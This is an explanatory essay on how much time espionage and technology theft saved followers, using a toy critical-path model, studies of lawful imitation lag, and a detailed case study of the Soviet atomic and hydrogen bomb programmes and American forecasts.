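# How Much Time Espionage and Technology Theft Have Saved in Catching Up

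## What does it mean to say that theft saved time, and how can it be measured?

Technology theft is taking designs, machines, production methods or know-how without the owner's consent. Governments have done it through intelligence services, and firms through bribed or departing employees, usually to catch up with someone who is ahead. Historians, courts and officials often describe the result as the time the follower saved, such as two years or ten.

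The most famous claim of this kind is that spies gave Stalin the atomic bomb years early. On 5 April 1951 Judge Irving Kaufman sentenced Julius and Ethel Rosenberg to death. A jury had convicted the New York couple of conspiring to pass defence secrets to the Soviet Union. Kaufman told them they had put the bomb into Russian hands "years before our best scientists predicted", in remarks reprinted in the Federal Judicial Center's *The Rosenberg Trial*.

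That sentence compares two dates. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. When it would have done so without spies can only be estimated, and Kaufman relied on a forecast. One forecast from the time is in the Central Intelligence Agency's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to the American president. It put the earliest remotely possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable one at mid-1953. The Soviets were almost four years ahead of the probable date and less than one year ahead of the earliest. The agency admitted in the memorandum that it could not determine how far the Soviet project had got, that it was extrapolating from American, British and Canadian experience, and that it had earlier underrated Soviet uranium reserves. Neither gap measures the effect of espionage, because a forecast based on so little information can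 be wrong by years even if nobody steals anything.

A *lead* is how much earlier one developer reaches a given capability than another. *Catch-up time* is how long a follower takes to reach a capability that the leader already has. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the theft, and *time saved* is the catch-up time in the counterfactual minus the catch-up time with the theft.

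The time saved by theft is measured against a programme that had no spies but could still use public information. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an account of much of its own bomb project, which the Soviet Union would have read even without spies. The historian Richard Rhodes estimates that spying saved the Soviets two years. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022), his main reason is that they learned in March 1943, rather than August 1945, that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb. How much sooner they could build a bomb because they learned this 29 months earlier depends on what else was delaying the programme.

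### A toy project

Suppose a hypothetical weapon needs a special material, which takes *m* = 48 months to make, and a design, which takes *d* = 30 months. Separate teams work on the two in parallel. Once both are ready, assembly takes *a* = 6 months, so the whole project takes max(*m*, *d*) + *a* = 48 + 6 = 54 months.

The *critical path* is the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date, here making the material and then assembly. If a spy delivers drawings that cut the design work from 30 months to 10, the project finishes no sooner, because the designers then wait 38 months for the material instead of 18. Stealing a better way of making the material, which cuts that job from 48 months to 36, would save 12 months.

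| What the follower steals | Material (months) | Design (months) | Assembly (months) | Total (months) | Time saved (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 | 30 | 6 | 54 | 0 |
| A design | 48 | 10 | 6 | 54 | 0 |
| A better process for the material | 36 | 30 | 6 | 42 | 12 |
| A much better process | 20 | 30 | 6 | 36 | 18 |
| The much better process and the design | 20 | 10 | 6 | 26 | 28 |

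Estimating the time saved by each theft separately and adding the results does not give the total time saved. The much better process takes 28 months off the material but only 18 off the project, because the design becomes the slower branch. The stolen design saves no time by itself, but it saves 10 months for a follower who has also stolen the process.

The toy model leaves out at least two things. First, managers can reassign people. If idle designers can help to build the material plant, a stolen design does shorten the critical path. Second, there may be several routes to the goal. Ord's diagram of what an atomic bomb required separates tasks that were all necessary from alternatives of which only one was needed, such as the methods of separating uranium isotopes. The finish date depends on the slowest of the necessary tasks, but among alternatives it depends on the quickest, provided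 that the follower picks it. Learning which route works can therefore save years for a follower who would have picked badly, but it may save only money for one who tries several routes at once, as the United States did.

A shortage of uranium held up the Soviet bomb at one stage. According to Ord, Igor Kurchatov, who headed the programme, judged that the stocks Soviet forces found in defeated Germany brought forward the start of their first plutonium reactor by about a year. The Soviets saved that year by obtaining ore and metal rather than technical drawings.

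### What a follower can take

The least a follower can learn is that a technology works, which tells it which lines of work to keep funding. During the Second World War, American, British and Soviet teams all gave up on the gas centrifuge as a way to separate uranium isotopes. After the war, small teams made it work with fairly minor changes drawn from existing engineering, and according to Ord it was about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. The wartime teams might well have continued if they had received one reliable report of a working centrifuge.

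A design helps more, because the follower can skip the variants that fail. With a physical specimen, engineers can measure what the drawings omit and take the object apart to work out how to make another, which is called *reverse engineering*. But they can learn much more from a specimen about the product than about how it was made. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked research managers in about 130 lines of American business to rate ways of learning about a rival's technology from 1 to 7. Reverse engineering averaged 4.83 for new products and only 4.07 for new production processes. The production process, including its temperatures, tolerances and machine settings, is therefore a separate thing to steal. Skilled people bring some knowledge of designs, products and processes with them, along with tacit knowledge, which is skill they have gained through practice and cannot fully write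 down.

These things also differ in how long their effect lasts. Suppose a leader brings out a new generation of some machine every 24 months, and a follower matches each one 36 months later. A stolen design brings one generation forward by 12 months. The follower is then 24 months behind, and at best it stays there. If its engineers never learned why the design looks as it does, the next generation may be 36 months late again. Suppose instead that the follower obtains machine tools and experienced engineers, and finishes every generation in 20 months. It gains only 4 months each time, but by the third generation it has gained as much as it would have from the stolen design, and after nine generations, or 15 years, it has caught up. A figure such as "two years saved" normally describes a single jump forward. It doesn't measure the follower's pace afterwards, which matters more over many generations.

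### Five ways to estimate time saved

Nobody can rerun history without the theft, so every estimate puts something in place of the missing date.

The people who took part know things that outsiders do not, but they also have reasons to distort them. A spymaster gains from a large estimate of the time saved, while a scientist who wants the credit gains from a small one. In 1994 Pavel Sudoplatov, who had run secret operations for Stalin, published a memoir making sensational claims about atomic espionage. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), Russia's own intelligence service dismissed the book as a mixture of fact, half-truth and invention, and said that Sudoplatov had had access to atomic matters for only 12 months.

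Official damage assessments start from the victim's files. The most influential is *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), which the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy compiled in the month the Rosenbergs were sentenced. It named four men who had betrayed secrets and concluded that together they had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The committee based this on its view that the American project would have been at least 18 months further along by 1951 if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned through spying by the end of 1945. This figure estimates what the secrets would have been worth to the United States, with its money and industry. It applies to the Soviet Union only if Soviet laboratories and factories could use the secrets equally fast. Assessors of this kind know what was stolen but much less about what the thief lacked.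 The committee also saw it as its task to defend the secrets, so it had little reason to prefer a low number.

A more concrete substitute is the date when the follower finishes its own later design. If a country first builds a copy and its engineers finish their own design two years later, the theft appears to have saved two years. That estimate is too high if the copy drew the best engineers away from the native design and delayed it, and too low if the engineers learned their trade on the copy and would have needed longer without it. As in the toy project, getting a design two years sooner brings the finished weapon forward only if the design was on the critical path.

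Another method is to compare the thief with followers who stole less. Ord lists the years in which five countries first had a fission bomb: the United States in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The Soviet Union's lead of three years over Britain and eleven over France can't be attributed to espionage alone, because these countries began at different times and spent very different sums. Britain had also worked inside the American project as an ally, so it knew a great deal without stealing and still came later. Countries that steal on a large scale also tend to want the result badly and pay for it, so a simple comparison counts time saved by that effort as time saved by theft.

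To avoid relying on one famous case, economists can compare many industries and test whether productivity grew faster in the sectors that received more stolen information. But spies do not choose sectors at random, which can bias the results. Theft may appear less effective than it was if intelligence agencies target the country's weakest sectors, or more effective if they target those receiving the most investment. This method also estimates a change in productivity, and converting that into months saved requires further assumptions.

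All five methods rely on incomplete records. Some thefts fail, for example because the factory cannot make the part from the stolen drawings. Few histories cover these failures, so an average over well-known cases overstates the time saved. Court records may understate it, since police sometimes stop a thief before the follower has used anything.

When a theft goes undetected, the progress it produced passes for the follower's own, which makes theft as a whole look less useful than it was. Known thieves may also get credit for what unknown ones delivered. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) reports that until 1995 the public knew of only two Soviet spies who had stolen atomic secrets from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and it investigates a fourth. The 1951 committee based its 18-month estimate on four people. One of them, the physicist Bruno Pontecorvo,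 had fled east in 1950, and the committee conceded that he might never have spied before that. The four did not include Theodore Hall, a physicist who, as Ord recounts, had given the Soviets a detailed description of the bomb in 1944. Klaus Fuchs, the committee's chief culprit, handed over documents on the same design. So the loss of Fuchs alone might have delayed the Soviets far less than the loss of every spy.

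### How fast lawful imitators catch up

The time saved by theft is the time a follower gains beyond what it could save legally by buying the product, reading what the leader publishes and hiring its staff. The economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner made the first systematic measurement of imitation time in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), and Mansfield later described their method in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. They collected data on 48 new products from large firms in the north-eastern United States that made chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Rivals had already brought out imitations of 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated what an imitation would take. They measured imitation time from the start of the imitator's applied research to the day its product went on sale.

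On average, imitation took about 70% as long as the original innovation and cost about 65% as much. But for about half of the products, imitation took either less than 40% or more than 100% of the original time, so some imitators were slower than the firm they copied. For one product in seven, imitation was no cheaper than innovation, often because the innovator had built up know-how through long experience that no patent disclosed.

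If the toy project were an average product of this kind, a lawful imitator would need about 38 months to do what took the leader 54. The thief who cut material production to 36 months, and otherwise worked alone, would need 42. That is 12 months less than a follower who learned nothing from outside would need, but about four months more than a lawful imitator of average speed.

Imitation time leaves out the wait before the imitator starts. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Mansfield used data from 100 American firms and found that rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and knew the detailed nature and operation of a new product or process within about a year. Levin and colleagues found these results roughly consistent with their own larger survey, and noted that the median answer for a new product was six to twelve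 months in nine of Mansfield's ten industries.

Real followers are slower than a simple combination of the two studies would suggest, because hearing that a competitor has decided to build something does not give them a product to copy. In that calculation, a rival who hears of a 54-month project after 12 to 18 months, starts at once and needs 38 months would finish between month 50 and month 56, about when the leader does. Levin and colleagues asked how long it takes to duplicate an innovation well enough to matter in the market. For a major new unpatented product, the typical answer was one to three years in 89 of 129 lines of business. For an ordinary unpatented product, it was more often six to twelve months. Their respondents also thought that only three to five firms could typically duplicate a major innovation.

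Some of the leakage happens through conversation. Von Hippel (1988) pointed out in *The Sources of Innovation* that engineers who cannot find what they need in-house or in print have a strong incentive to ask colleagues in the trade, and that the colleagues most likely to know often work for competitors. But the managers in the Levin survey rated conversations with the innovator's employees lowest of seven ways to learn about a rival's technology, and the follower's own research highest. Doing research also builds *absorptive capacity*, the ability to understand and use outside knowledge, which a thief needs as much as a lawful imitator does.

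These surveys are about forty years old and cover American firms, and product development has sped up since. *An Empirical Study of Declining Lead Times*, by Poletti, Engelland and Ling, compared product launches over the twenty years to 2004 and found that the time first movers needed kept falling significantly. The ratio of 70% may still hold, but the old figures in months need checking before they are applied to a present-day industry.

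Theft saves the least time when rivals would soon learn the same things lawfully. If they would learn how a product works within a year anyway, a spy who delivers the details on the first day brings that knowledge forward by at most a year. The theft brings a rival's own product forward by less than that if something other than knowledge was holding it up. A spy in a secret weapons programme may bring knowledge forward by much more, because rivals cannot buy the weapon and take it apart.

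## How many years did spying save the Soviet atomic bomb?

The Soviet Union had informants inside the British and American atomic projects for most of the Second World War, and the first bomb it tested, on 29 August 1949, followed an American design. Published estimates of the time this saved range from a few months to ten years. They differ so much partly because the spies sent several kinds of information, some of which did not affect the date of the first test.

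### What the spies sent, and what Kurchatov did with it

The first reports came from London, where in September 1941 a Soviet agent described a meeting at which British officials concluded that they could have a bomb in two years. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) identifies the agent as the British diplomat Donald Maclean. Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, summarised the British work for Stalin in March 1942. Stalin at first suspected that someone had planted such reports to draw resources away from the war. The Soviet government set up a project only in February 1943, with Kurchatov as its scientific head, and in April 1944 his Moscow laboratory still had only 74 employees, 25 of them scientists.

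The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist who worked for the British and offered his services to the Soviet embassy in London in 1941. In 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating uranium isotopes, then at Los Alamos from August 1944 to June 1946. He gave the Soviets a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The Soviet Nuclear Weapons Program* (1997).

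Other people at Los Alamos also passed on information about the bomb. Hall was 19 when he decided to spy (Wellerstein, *Why spy?*, 2015). Oscar Seborer, whom historians identified only in 2019, supplied design information between 1944 and 1946 (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019). David Greenglass, an army machinist, gave the Soviets sketches and a diagram but could not provide a mathematical formula that a Soviet official asked for. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy ranked him the least useful of the four spies it assessed. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist on the Canadian project, knew more about reactors than about bombs. Shortly before the war ended, he gave a Soviet officer in Montreal small samples of two uranium isotopes, and he later confessed to writing a general report as well.

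By July 1943 Kurchatov had gone through 237 reports from the United States. Shamberg gives the subjects of most of them. Ten dealt with a uranium bomb, and 163 with isotope separation, reactors or uranium chemistry. So at that stage the spies were mostly telling him how the Americans meant to produce the material for a bomb. He wrote to Mikhail Pervukhin, one of the officials supervising the project, that espionage had yielded very important guidelines for Soviet research (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995).

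Kurchatov also feared the material might be a fabrication meant to mislead Soviet science, so his scientists checked it by experiment and calculation. Having several sources who did not know of each other helped, because their agreement made the material more credible. The committee thought even Greenglass's sketches had some value as confirmation of what Fuchs had sent.

Secrecy inside the Soviet project added to the work. Only Kurchatov saw all the intelligence, and he passed parts of it to a handful of others. Most engineers received general instructions and had to justify their technical choices for themselves. Many learned in the 1990s that they had been following an American design. Wellerstein thinks it is hard to say how much time the spies saved, because the Soviets redid all the work independently.

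### The estimates and the reasoning behind them

The committee's figure of 18 months "as a minimum" depends on the idea that spies let Soviet scientists skip American mistakes. The United States had built three plants to enrich uranium, each using a different process, because it could not tell in advance which would work best. Gaseous diffusion proved far superior, and Fuchs had worked on it. The committee reasoned that the Soviets could therefore go straight to gaseous diffusion.

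Nothing that Fuchs revealed about enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion can have brought forward the test of August 1949, because the first Soviet bomb contained plutonium. The Soviet diffusion plant in the Urals was also in trouble from the time its first units started up in 1948. Machines broke down, and almost no highly enriched gas reached the final stages. Beria visited, gave the engineers three months to fix the problems and hinted that they would otherwise go to prison.

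The committee saw part of this difficulty. It noted that Fuchs knew more about enriching uranium than about making plutonium, and suggested that Pontecorvo might have filled the gap with reactor data from 1943 onward, though it had no proof that he had. Its estimate of 18 months also covered more than the date of a test. It applied to the whole Soviet atomic programme and to Russia's ability to mount an atomic offensive, which needs a stockpile. Knowing the best way to enrich uranium helps a country much more in building a stockpile than in setting off a single plutonium bomb.

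The committee's report reprinted a much higher estimate by William Laurence, a *New York Times* science reporter who had visited Los Alamos during the war. He wrote that Fuchs's former colleagues there believed Fuchs had saved the Soviets at least a year, but Laurence himself was convinced that it was at least three years and possibly ten. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin recalls that Laurence had forecast in November 1948 that the Soviets were still about four years from a bomb. They tested one nine months later. The forecast was off by about three years, so Laurence's minimum is roughly what he would have got by blaming Fuchs for the whole error.

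Later writers usually credit the historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), with an estimate of one to two years, close to Rhodes's two. Carnegie Corporation of New York described his view more loosely as months or even years. Holloway told an interviewer for the Nuclear Museum that very little on this history had come out in Russia when he was finishing the book, and that he decided not to wait for more. His estimate therefore predates the release of most of the Russian documents.

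Retired Soviet intelligence officers have claimed a larger share of the credit. Sudoplatov and Leonid Kvasnikov, who had directed scientific intelligence, wrote that the Soviet Union owed its bombs mainly to stolen material. *Dividing the glory of the fathers* (1993) added previously unpublished information from another veteran, Colonel Vladimir Barkovski.

The scientists objected strongly. In *The Khariton version* (1993), Khariton and Smirnov denied that intelligence officers, rather than physicists, were responsible for the first bomb. Yuli Khariton, its chief designer, had acknowledged to a Russian newspaper in 1992 that it was a replica of the American bomb, and said that any other choice would have been inadmissible at the time. But he argued that stolen papers were useless without trained people who had laboratories and an industry behind them. In 1994 Russia's foreign intelligence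 service largely agreed, calling its own part subsidiary. One of its senior officials, Vyacheslav Trubnikov, said that an atomic bomb is not something a person can just look at and copy, as The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* reported.

The dispute over whether scientists or spies deserve the credit does little to settle how much time spying saved. Soviet scientists could have done nearly all the work and still finished a year sooner than they would have without spying. Shamberg, who sides with the scientists, cites several publications according to which the American design saved them a year of work. Saving a year of design work would have produced the bomb a full year earlier only if nothing else was holding up the project.

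### Was the project waiting for a design or for plutonium?

The project had two main branches, as in the toy example of a material and a design. Shamberg's dates show how they ran.

| Date | Plutonium | Bomb design |
|---|---|---|
| December 1944 | First ingot of pure uranium metal | |
| 1945 | German uranium reaches the Soviet Union | Fuchs's description arrives |
| April 1946 | Design of a production reactor already under way | Government founds a weapons laboratory at Sarov |
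| December 1946 | First reactor runs in Moscow | |
| June 1948 | Production reactor starts in the Urals | |
| January 1949 | Production reactor stops for major repairs | Main design problems solved |
| April 1949 | First plutonium metal | Tests continue |
| Early August 1949 | Plutonium parts ready | |
| 29 August 1949 | First test | First test |

The designers had solved their main problems seven months before the plutonium parts were ready, and they spent those months on a large programme of testing. If none of that testing was essential, an extra year of design work would have delayed the bomb test by only five months, because the plutonium parts would not have been ready for the first seven anyway. If the testing needed all seven months, the delay would have been a full year.

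The official deadlines give some support to the shorter figure. In February 1948 the government ordered the laboratory to present the plutonium bomb by 1 March 1949. On that day no plutonium metal existed, and the reactor meant to make it was still under repair. It is therefore unlikely that the plutonium was ready before the bomb design.

The same decree also suggests that the design was not easy. An earlier one had called for experimental models by September 1947, and the designers missed that date by well over a year even though they had an American description to work from. The government attributed the delay to novelty and unforeseen difficulties. Without a tested model to follow, the designers might have fallen behind by more than the year that Shamberg's sources mention.

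### Ore, metal and German chemists

Making plutonium required uranium, and for years the Soviet Union had almost none. According to Gordin, an American-led trust controlled 97% of the world's known supply. In April 1945 the Soviet mines in Central Asia had 565 workers, and donkeys and camels carried some of the ore down from the Pamir mountains. Kurchatov needed about 50 tons of uranium for his first reactor, but the ingot produced in December 1944 weighed little more than a kilogram.

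Boris Chirkov, who ran those mines, remembered Stalin telling him that the country should have a bomb within about five years, and that Kurchatov had assured the leadership this was realistic if he could get uranium. Kurchatov had by then been reading stolen reports for about two years or more, but no spy could send him useful amounts of uranium.

The first large supply of uranium came from Germany. In May 1945 the Soviet government sent a team that included Khariton to look for the remains of the German nuclear project. The team found about 100 tons of uranium compounds, part of which was ore that the Germans had taken from occupied Belgium. A factory at Elektrostal, near Moscow, turned the compounds into metal for the first Soviet reactor. Kurchatov judged that this German uranium saved a year on the reactor.

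The Soviets also recruited people who knew how to process uranium. Nikolaus Riehl, who had worked for the firm that made uranium metal in Nazi Germany, went to Elektrostal with several colleagues. He later received the highest Soviet civilian honour for his work on producing the pure metal. By the end of 1948 there were about 300 German specialists and skilled workers in the Soviet Union, though none of them worked on the bomb itself. But when the diffusion plant ran into trouble and its director invited some of the Germans to inspect it, they were so astonished by its size and technical level that they had nothing to suggest.

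A year saved on the first reactor may have saved less than a year on the bomb. Engineers started designing the production reactor in March 1946, nine months before the first one ran, and other ore soon began to arrive. Eastern Europe sent ore containing 60 tons of uranium in 1946, 209 tons in 1947 and 447 tons in 1948. In 1947 and 1948, that was more than three times what the Central Asian mines produced. Without German uranium, the project could have used ore from these sources to make up some of the lost time. But it could not have made up all of it, because engineers used experiments on the first reactor to decide the size of the production reactor and how to run it.

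Even without spies, the Soviet Union would have had the uranium and the chemists, so Kurchatov's year should not count towards the time that spying saved.

Nuclear Weapon Archive states that the first Soviet reactor was apparently based on an American one at Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State. Wellerstein is more cautious about the Soviet production reactor, which resembled Hanford's in several ways but differed in others, though there was apparently some spying at Hanford. He found that the Americans took about 22 months to get from their first reactor to their first production reactor and the Soviets about 19, and he remarks that a saving of three months would not be very much.

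The United States took just over 31 months to get from its first reactor in December 1942 to its first bomb test in July 1945. The Soviet Union took 32 months to get from its first reactor to its first test, even though it had American reports on reactors and a tested bomb design.

That does not prove the reports were useless, because the Soviet Union, poorer and recovering from an invasion, might have needed much longer without them. It also had other ways of keeping up. About 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, built the plutonium works in 1947 and 1948. Gordin argues that uranium supply, ruined industry and the needs of civilians slowed the Soviets down, as the American general Leslie Groves had predicted. But Groves, he argues, had not accounted for Stalin's ability to force the whole economy to overcome these problems.

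### What the Soviets could have known without spies

After 6 August 1945 everyone knew that an atomic bomb worked. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) calls the certainty that one could be built an incalculable advantage. That certainty also changed Soviet priorities. After four years of secret reports, the Soviet project still had resources that Khariton and Smirnov later described as "insignificant". Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put Beria at the head of a special committee that could give orders to any ministry.

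The Smyth Report came out in the same month, and the Soviets had translated it by the end of the year. Shamberg writes that their physicists could use it to study the scale of the American effort and the technical demands of the machinery, and that it led them to choose gaseous diffusion as their main method of enriching uranium. If so, a published book could have given the Soviets the advantage that the congressional committee attributed to Fuchs. Wellerstein judges that, on plutonium, the report was a decent outline for anyone starting to develop a reactor, though not a blueprint for one.

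Many American scientists argued in the late 1940s that the only real secret had been whether a bomb was possible, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. The Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, in which a few young American physicists designed a bomb without access to secrets, gave this view some support, but only about design. Groves and like-minded officers replied that an atomic industry depends on countless tricks of the trade, which a newcomer must laboriously reinvent, and that written information about some of them would speed up the work. Wellerstein sees some merit in both positions. They are compatible if the Soviets used published sources to choose their approach and stolen papers to save some of the work of carrying it out.

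The most important thing that only the spies contributed may therefore have been an early start. In 1942 the physicist Georgi Flerov noticed that American, British and German journals had stopped printing papers on fission, concluded that all three countries were working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin. Shamberg judges that the letter was not decisive and only added to the reports from intelligence agents. So without those agents there might have been no project in 1943.

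In those first two and a half years, Kurchatov chose plutonium as his main goal, gathered a small staff and built a cyclotron that made the first traces of it. Geologists began looking for uranium, and by August 1945 a Moscow factory had a process for making pure graphite for the reactor. This was useful preparation, but the laboratory had only 25 scientists and was working in wartime. A programme that began in August 1945 with Stalin's full support could have repeated much of this work within several months, perhaps a year. Rhodes bases his estimate on 29 months' notice about plutonium, but most of those months fell in this period, when the Soviets could do little with the knowledge.

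### The Soviet design of 1951

Khariton's laboratory was working on its own bomb while it built the copy. It tested its own design on 24 September 1951, almost 25 months after it tested the copy. The new bomb weighed little more than half as much as the copy and was about twice as powerful. Taken at face value, the interval between the two tests is the time the copy saved.

That is probably too long, for several reasons. Khariton and Smirnov wrote that the decision to copy forced them to slow down work on their own, more efficient design. Experiments on it began in the spring of 1948, and in 1949 four of the physicists reported that calculations and tests had shown it was better. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, Beria had kept some of the improvements in the 1951 bomb out of the first one. So at least part of the native design was available by 1949, and a laboratory that could focus on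 it would have finished sooner.

The date of the second test also depended on more than the design. Nuclear Weapon Archive attributes the long gap to the production system, which was inefficient and dangerous after the rush to build the first bomb and took tremendous effort to reorganise. Shamberg writes that the 1951 bomb used enriched uranium, in which case it had to wait for the troubled diffusion plant, but Nuclear Weapon Archive describes it as a plutonium bomb. A second design was also less urgent once the Soviet Union had shown that it could set off a bomb. Before 1949, the laboratory could also have tested something cruder than the 1951 bomb.

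Copying also taught the designers a good deal, so the gap between the two successful tests may understate the time that spying saved. They learned to make and test the components, and they saw a complete bomb explode. Without that practice, their own design might have taken longer or failed at the first attempt. Khariton told The Independent that his team had been working on a design, but they chose the American plan because it had already been tested and they knew it would work. A failed test would have used up scarce plutonium and exposed the scientists to punishment by Beria, and it might have delayed the bomb by months. The stolen design helped protect them against that risk, a benefit that comparing two successful tests can't measure.

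The available evidence isn't enough to separate the two effects. The reasons for thinking 25 months is too long are more numerous and better documented than the reasons for thinking it too short, so it is a rough upper limit on the time the stolen design saved. The true figure could be higher, because nobody knows how much time the practice saved.

### What the missed forecasts measure

American forecasts seem to offer another way to date a Soviet bomb without spies, since the forecasters made no allowance for spying, but the result depends entirely on whose forecast one uses. According to Gordin, Groves seems not to have considered spying at all, though he knew more than most about the Soviet penetration of his project. Steury notes that the CIA's analysts believed until at least 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying.

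| Forecaster | When | Expected date of a Soviet bomb | Apparent time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | About the end of 1947 | None: the bomb was 20 months late |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About October 1951 | 26 months |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 | 16 months |
| CIA, "most probable" date | July 1948 | Mid-1953 | 46 months |
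| Leslie Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | About 1965 | 16 years |

The British figure is close to the congressional committee's 18 months, but this is a coincidence. The British expected a bomb in January 1951 mainly because they thought the Soviets were short of uranium, and they did not estimate what spies might have contributed.

Some forecasters also meant a first test by "having a bomb" while others meant a stockpile, and Gordin found that most were vague. Many settled on "five years" and kept repeating it, so the forecast gradually shifted from five years after 1945 to five years after whenever they were speaking. Houghton's *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013) found that many American estimates relied solely on American and German experience, with no information from the Soviet Union.

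The CIA's forecast was wrong mostly because its analysts underestimated the Soviet uranium supply. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Over the next two years they moved towards the later date, and on 24 August 1949, five days before the test, they repeated that mid-1953 was the most probable date. They relied on prewar geological surveys, which showed little uranium on Soviet territory, and they believed that export controls were leaving the project badly short of equipment.

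The analysts had good evidence to the contrary. Early in 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. The Soviets could only have used that much pure calcium to make uranium metal, and shipping papers showed some of it going to Elektrostal. The analysts calculated that it was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month. They set this evidence aside because the geological surveys implied that the Soviets could not have the ore.

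If the forecasters had interpreted the calcium shipments better, they would have predicted a much earlier date, even without suspecting a spy. Espionage therefore accounts for only part of the 46 months between the test and mid-1953. The gap also reflects this mistake, as well as the German specialists, the Smyth Report and the knowledge that a bomb worked, which the forecasters left out. In his remarks to the Rosenbergs, Judge Kaufman was also blaming them for the forecasters' errors.

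### A reasoned range

Without spies, the Soviet programme would still have known from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb worked, and it would have had the Smyth Report, German uranium and Stalin's backing. In the most favourable case, it would have lost little time on plutonium and needed an extra year for the design. It would have spent seven months of that year waiting for plutonium anyway, so the first test would have slipped by about five months, to early 1950.

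In a bad case, the Soviets would have had no project before August 1945, and plutonium would have come up to a year later. Without a tested model, the designers would have needed another year and a half to two years, or would have had a failure first. These delays would have overlapped, so they should not be added together. The first test would have come sometime in 1951, up to two years late. The Soviets' own design suggests a similar limit.

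Spying therefore probably saved between about six months and two years, and the best single guess is a year or a little more. The committee's estimate of 18 months falls within this range, but the evidence does not support treating it as a minimum. Without spying, the first Soviet test would most likely have taken place in the second half of 1950 or early 1951, still about two and a half years before the date the CIA considered most probable.

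## Did theft save as much time in other nuclear programmes?

The first Soviet atomic bomb copied a design the Americans had already tested. Soviet spies also sent home American work on the hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to start fusion in light elements and can be far more powerful than a fission bomb alone. The hydrogen bomb work was unfinished and turned out to be mistaken.

### A stolen idea that did not work

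When Fuchs left Los Alamos in June 1946, the Americans were working on a hydrogen bomb design that historians call the Classical Super, in which a fission bomb would ignite part of the fusion fuel and the reaction would spread through the rest. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue in January 1950. Within a year, calculations had shown that the fuel would be extremely hard to ignite and that the reaction would probably die out. Hans Bethe, who had led the wartime theorists at Los Alamos, wrote in a secret 1952 memorandum that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information must have failed in the same way. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, drew on that memorandum and called Fuchs's hydrogen bomb secrets "worse than worthless".

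The Soviets did pursue the failed idea, which they called the Tube. Goncharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb of 1955, describes the programme in *The Race Accelerates* (1996). In February 1950 the government ordered work on the Tube and on a rival Soviet design, the "layer cake". Theorists at five institutes studied the Tube until they proved it could not work, and officials confirmed the decision to drop it only in early 1954. The Americans had lost faith in their version by the end of 1950, so the Soviet Union spent about three more years on the idea than they did.

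But the stolen reports also helped bring together the people who had a better idea. When Fuchs's theoretical papers arrived in 1948, the government passed its first resolutions on the subject and brought in a group under the physicist Igor Tamm. One member, Andrei Sakharov, soon thought of the layer cake.

The papers even contained part of the right answer, a device in which radiation from a fission bomb would compress fusion fuel. Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann had worked on it in 1946. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) reports that Edward Teller, the strongest American advocate of the hydrogen bomb, cited this in 1952 as evidence that Fuchs had given away something valuable. Soviet scientists thought a simpler arrangement would do the same job. They kept the Fuchs–von Neumann design as a backup and, as Goncharov reports, never analysed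 it. The Americans began studying such a device more intensively in October 1949 and chose it for a test, and it helped Teller find the design that worked.

### From the layer cake to the two-stage bomb

Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam worked out that two-stage design in early 1951. It uses radiation from a fission bomb to compress a separate fusion stage. The first American test, in November 1952, used an apparatus far too heavy to serve as a weapon.

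The Soviet layer cake, tested on 12 August 1953, used ordinary explosives to compress layers of fission and fusion material. It was about 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, and an aircraft could carry it. American experts who studied its fallout decided that it was not a true hydrogen bomb, because its designers could not increase its power without limit. Many historians have since treated it as a dead end, but Wellerstein and Geist argue that it became the second stage of the later two-stage bomb. In January 1954 Sakharov and his colleague Yakov Zel'dovich sketched a heavy box with a fission bomb at one end and what looks like a layer cake at the other. Work on the layer cake had also given the Soviets methods of calculation and a supply of solid fusion fuel that they needed for a two-stage bomb.

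The January sketch still relied on hot gases for compression and lacked the main idea, which was to use radiation instead. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a very powerful bomb, and the news reached Soviet scientists. Goncharov writes that they concluded the Americans must have an effective method, and that it had to be a two-stage bomb because it could be neither the Tube nor a bigger layer cake. In March and April they realised that radiation could do the compressing. They dropped the finished bomb from an aircraft on 22 November 1955.

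The United States carried out its first two-stage test about 20 months after Teller and Ulam's report of March 1951. The Soviet Union also took about 20 months to get from the idea to its test, so it fell three years behind before it had the idea. A spy who reported the idea in 1951 might have saved the Soviets much of those three years, though some of their factories would not have been ready.

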